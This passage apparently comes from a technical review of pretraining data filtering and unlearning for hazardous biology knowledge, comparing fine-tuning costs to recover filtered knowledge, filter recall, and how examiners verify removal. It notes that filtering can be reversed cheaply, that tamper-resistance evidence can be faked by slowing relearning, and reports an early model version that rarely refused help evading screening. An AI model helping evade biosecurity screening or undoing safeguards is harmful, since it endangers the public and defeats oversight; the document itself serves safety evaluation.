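| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering with suppression (DETER) | 2.09 million |

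DETER needed about 20 times as much fine-tuning as filtering alone, and its advantage grew with model size. Its loss on ordinary text stayed within 0.03 of the filtered model's, but it did somewhat worse on biology questions.

If the forget set is the documents the filter removed, the model trained with filtering alone is the retrained reference. An examiner could tell the DETER model from it by fine-tuning both on half a million PubMed tokens, after which only the reference would have caught up with the unfiltered model. The examiner might not need the weights, because the DETER model is also much worse at medical questions before any fine-tuning. The DETER model therefore fails retraining-indistinguishability, but a safety team would have no reason to object, since it fails by being harder to teach than a model that never saw the documents.

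The absolute numbers are less impressive, since 2.09 million tokens of fine-tuning would cost about 4 cents at Maiwald and colleagues' prices. Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge that these budgets are small and that every model they tested reached the unfiltered model's loss. On medical questions, though, the DETER model was still behind the filtered one when fine-tuning ended.

### Why the durability figures disagree

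Studies of filtering seem to reach very different results on how much fine-tuning a filtered model can withstand. The table gives the cost of one attempt, using Maiwald and colleagues' prices for the first two rows.

| What the filter removed | Measure of recovery | Fine-tuning on the subject | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, from a 1-billion-parameter model | Loss on PubMed papers | 0.1 million tokens | under 1 cent |
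| Biology, from a 254-million-parameter model | Loss on Wikipedia's biology articles | 85–92 million tokens | about 1 dollar |
| Viral proteins, from a 3-billion-parameter model | Loss on viral proteins | up to 1.4 billion tokens | 47–79 dollars |
| Hazardous biology, from a 6.9-billion-parameter model | Accuracy on WMDP questions | resisted for up to 305 million tokens | about 50 dollars |

The PubMed figure is probably so low because Glarou and Jaggi's unfiltered model had trained on web pages and was not fine-tuned on PubMed. A filtered model could therefore catch up partly by learning the style of biomedical papers, without learning much medicine. Shilov and colleagues' unfiltered model had already trained on about 137 million tokens of Wikipedia's biology articles, so learning the style gave the filtered models little advantage. They needed roughly two-thirds as much biology text as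 the unfiltered model had seen, which is close to learning the subject from scratch.

Multiple-choice accuracy can also improve later than loss. Suppose fine-tuning raises the probability of the right answer from 10% to 24%, but the model still assigns 30% to a wrong answer. The loss on the right answer falls from 2.3 to 1.4, while accuracy stays at zero. O'Brien and colleagues judged recovery by accuracy, so part of the durability they report may be due to accuracy being slower than loss to show recovery.

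Maiwald and colleagues interpret the same experiment less favourably. They estimate that one full fine-tuning run of ten thousand steps costs about 50 dollars, and conclude that anyone with a suitable dataset could reverse the filtering for less than 100 dollars. O'Brien and colleagues describe their models as substantially resistant over the same number of steps. Both descriptions can be fair, because earlier safeguards failed after far fewer steps, but a run of this length is still very cheap.

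Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. Two sets of weights can give exactly the same answers but change at different speeds under fine-tuning. When they rewrote the weights of O'Brien and colleagues' filtered model in this way, it learned a set of WMDP biology questions about as well as the unfiltered model did in the same number of steps. Rewriting the unfiltered model made it learn more slowly than the filtered one, even though nothing had been removed from it.

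Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may provide little or no resistance to fine-tuning, which goes somewhat beyond their evidence. On questions left out of the fine-tuning, the rewritten filtered model still scored lower than the unfiltered one (54% versus 60%), though three runs are too few to be sure of the difference. They also sped up only the filtered model in their main comparison, although rewriting the unfiltered model might have made it faster too.

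A developer could make an unlearned model relearn as slowly as a filtered reference without removing any knowledge, so matching speeds are weak evidence of removal. An examiner should try to speed up relearning in both models before comparing them. The order of training can also affect relearning speed. Rosati and colleagues found that a small language model tended to relearn a subject faster if that subject had first appeared late in its training.

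### What an imperfect filter leaves behind

Every filtered reference depends on the filter's recall, the share of hazardous text that it catches. If a corpus contains H hazardous tokens, the reference trains on the ones the filter misses:

missed tokens = (1 − recall) × H

Suppose a corpus contains 100 million hazardous tokens and the filter catches 98% of them, which was the recall of O'Brien and colleagues' list of terms in their test. The reference model then trains on the 2 million that remain. A larger model trained on ten times as much of the same kind of text would see 20 million. If a model needs 5 million tokens to learn a dangerous method, the larger model would learn it even though the smaller one didn't. Preventing this would require a filter with recall above 99.5%.

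The threshold of 5 million is invented, but the problem is real. Shilov and colleagues cite research on data poisoning in which the number of harmful examples needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models grew. In their bilingual experiment, a filter that missed even a little of the Spanish text left the model noticeably better at Spanish. Roland and colleagues labelled only half of their data, so the filter removed half of the specialist text. The filtered models still predicted that text as well as an unfiltered model would after 85% of its training. With GRAM, the figure was 60%.

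A contaminated reference model makes unlearning look better than it is. Suppose a clean reference would score 25% on a test of hazardous knowledge, but relevant papers left in its training data by mistake raise its score to 31%. An unlearned model that scores 32% would then appear to be one point from the target when it is seven points away.

A filter that removes too much causes the opposite error. More than half of the documents that O'Brien and colleagues' list of terms flagged were harmless. If the filter removes ordinary virology textbooks, the reference model may score 45% on a first-year exam where a correctly retrained model would score 60%. A faithfully unlearned model that scores 60% then appears to have kept too much. The two errors can partly cancel in an overall score, which makes them harder to notice.

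Rathi and Radford found that the first few labelling errors do the most harm. They recommend that a developer with a poor classifier filter more aggressively, since a large enough model can still learn harmless subjects from the remaining data. This is sensible for a product, but a reference model trained this way would have unusually little knowledge of neighbouring subjects.

Examiners could estimate the contamination using Shilov and colleagues' method for measuring leaks. They would train several small models on clean data with known amounts of hazardous text added, and record the loss for each amount. They could then compare these losses with that of a supposedly clean model of the same size to estimate roughly how much hazardous text it had, in effect, learned from. This requires some data known to be clean, but carefully checking a small corpus by hand is more realistic than checking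 a whole pretraining set.

### What developers disclose

An outside examiner can't correct for a filter without knowing what it removed. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several leading developers mentioned filtering harmful content, but none gave precise details of what they removed, how much they removed, or how they judged the result. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that model cards, the documents developers publish about their models, often still omit the amount of data filtered and the compute spent on filtering.

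Developers can also filter pretraining data for reasons unrelated to weapons. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal data from the pretraining corpus of the Beam language model, and leaves filters for individual harms to future work. A Beam model trained without that filtering would therefore be no use as a reference for hazardous biology.

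Outside testers usually compare versions of a model that differ in their safeguards. For SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI supplied several such versions of its flagship model, all built on the same underlying checkpoint. The tests found that, with the separate biological classifiers switched off, an early version rarely refused requests for help with evading screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused them all. But comparing these versions can't show what the model would know if OpenAI had left certain documents out of its training, because every version learned from the same data.

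Disclosure matters most when a developer uses filtering to justify publishing a model's weights. The UK AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) reports that developers have sometimes done this. To support that justification, a developer could publish results for a matched pair of smaller models, one filtered and one not, along with the filter's estimated recall. O'Brien and colleagues went further and released the models themselves, which let Rosati and colleagues test and dispute their claims.
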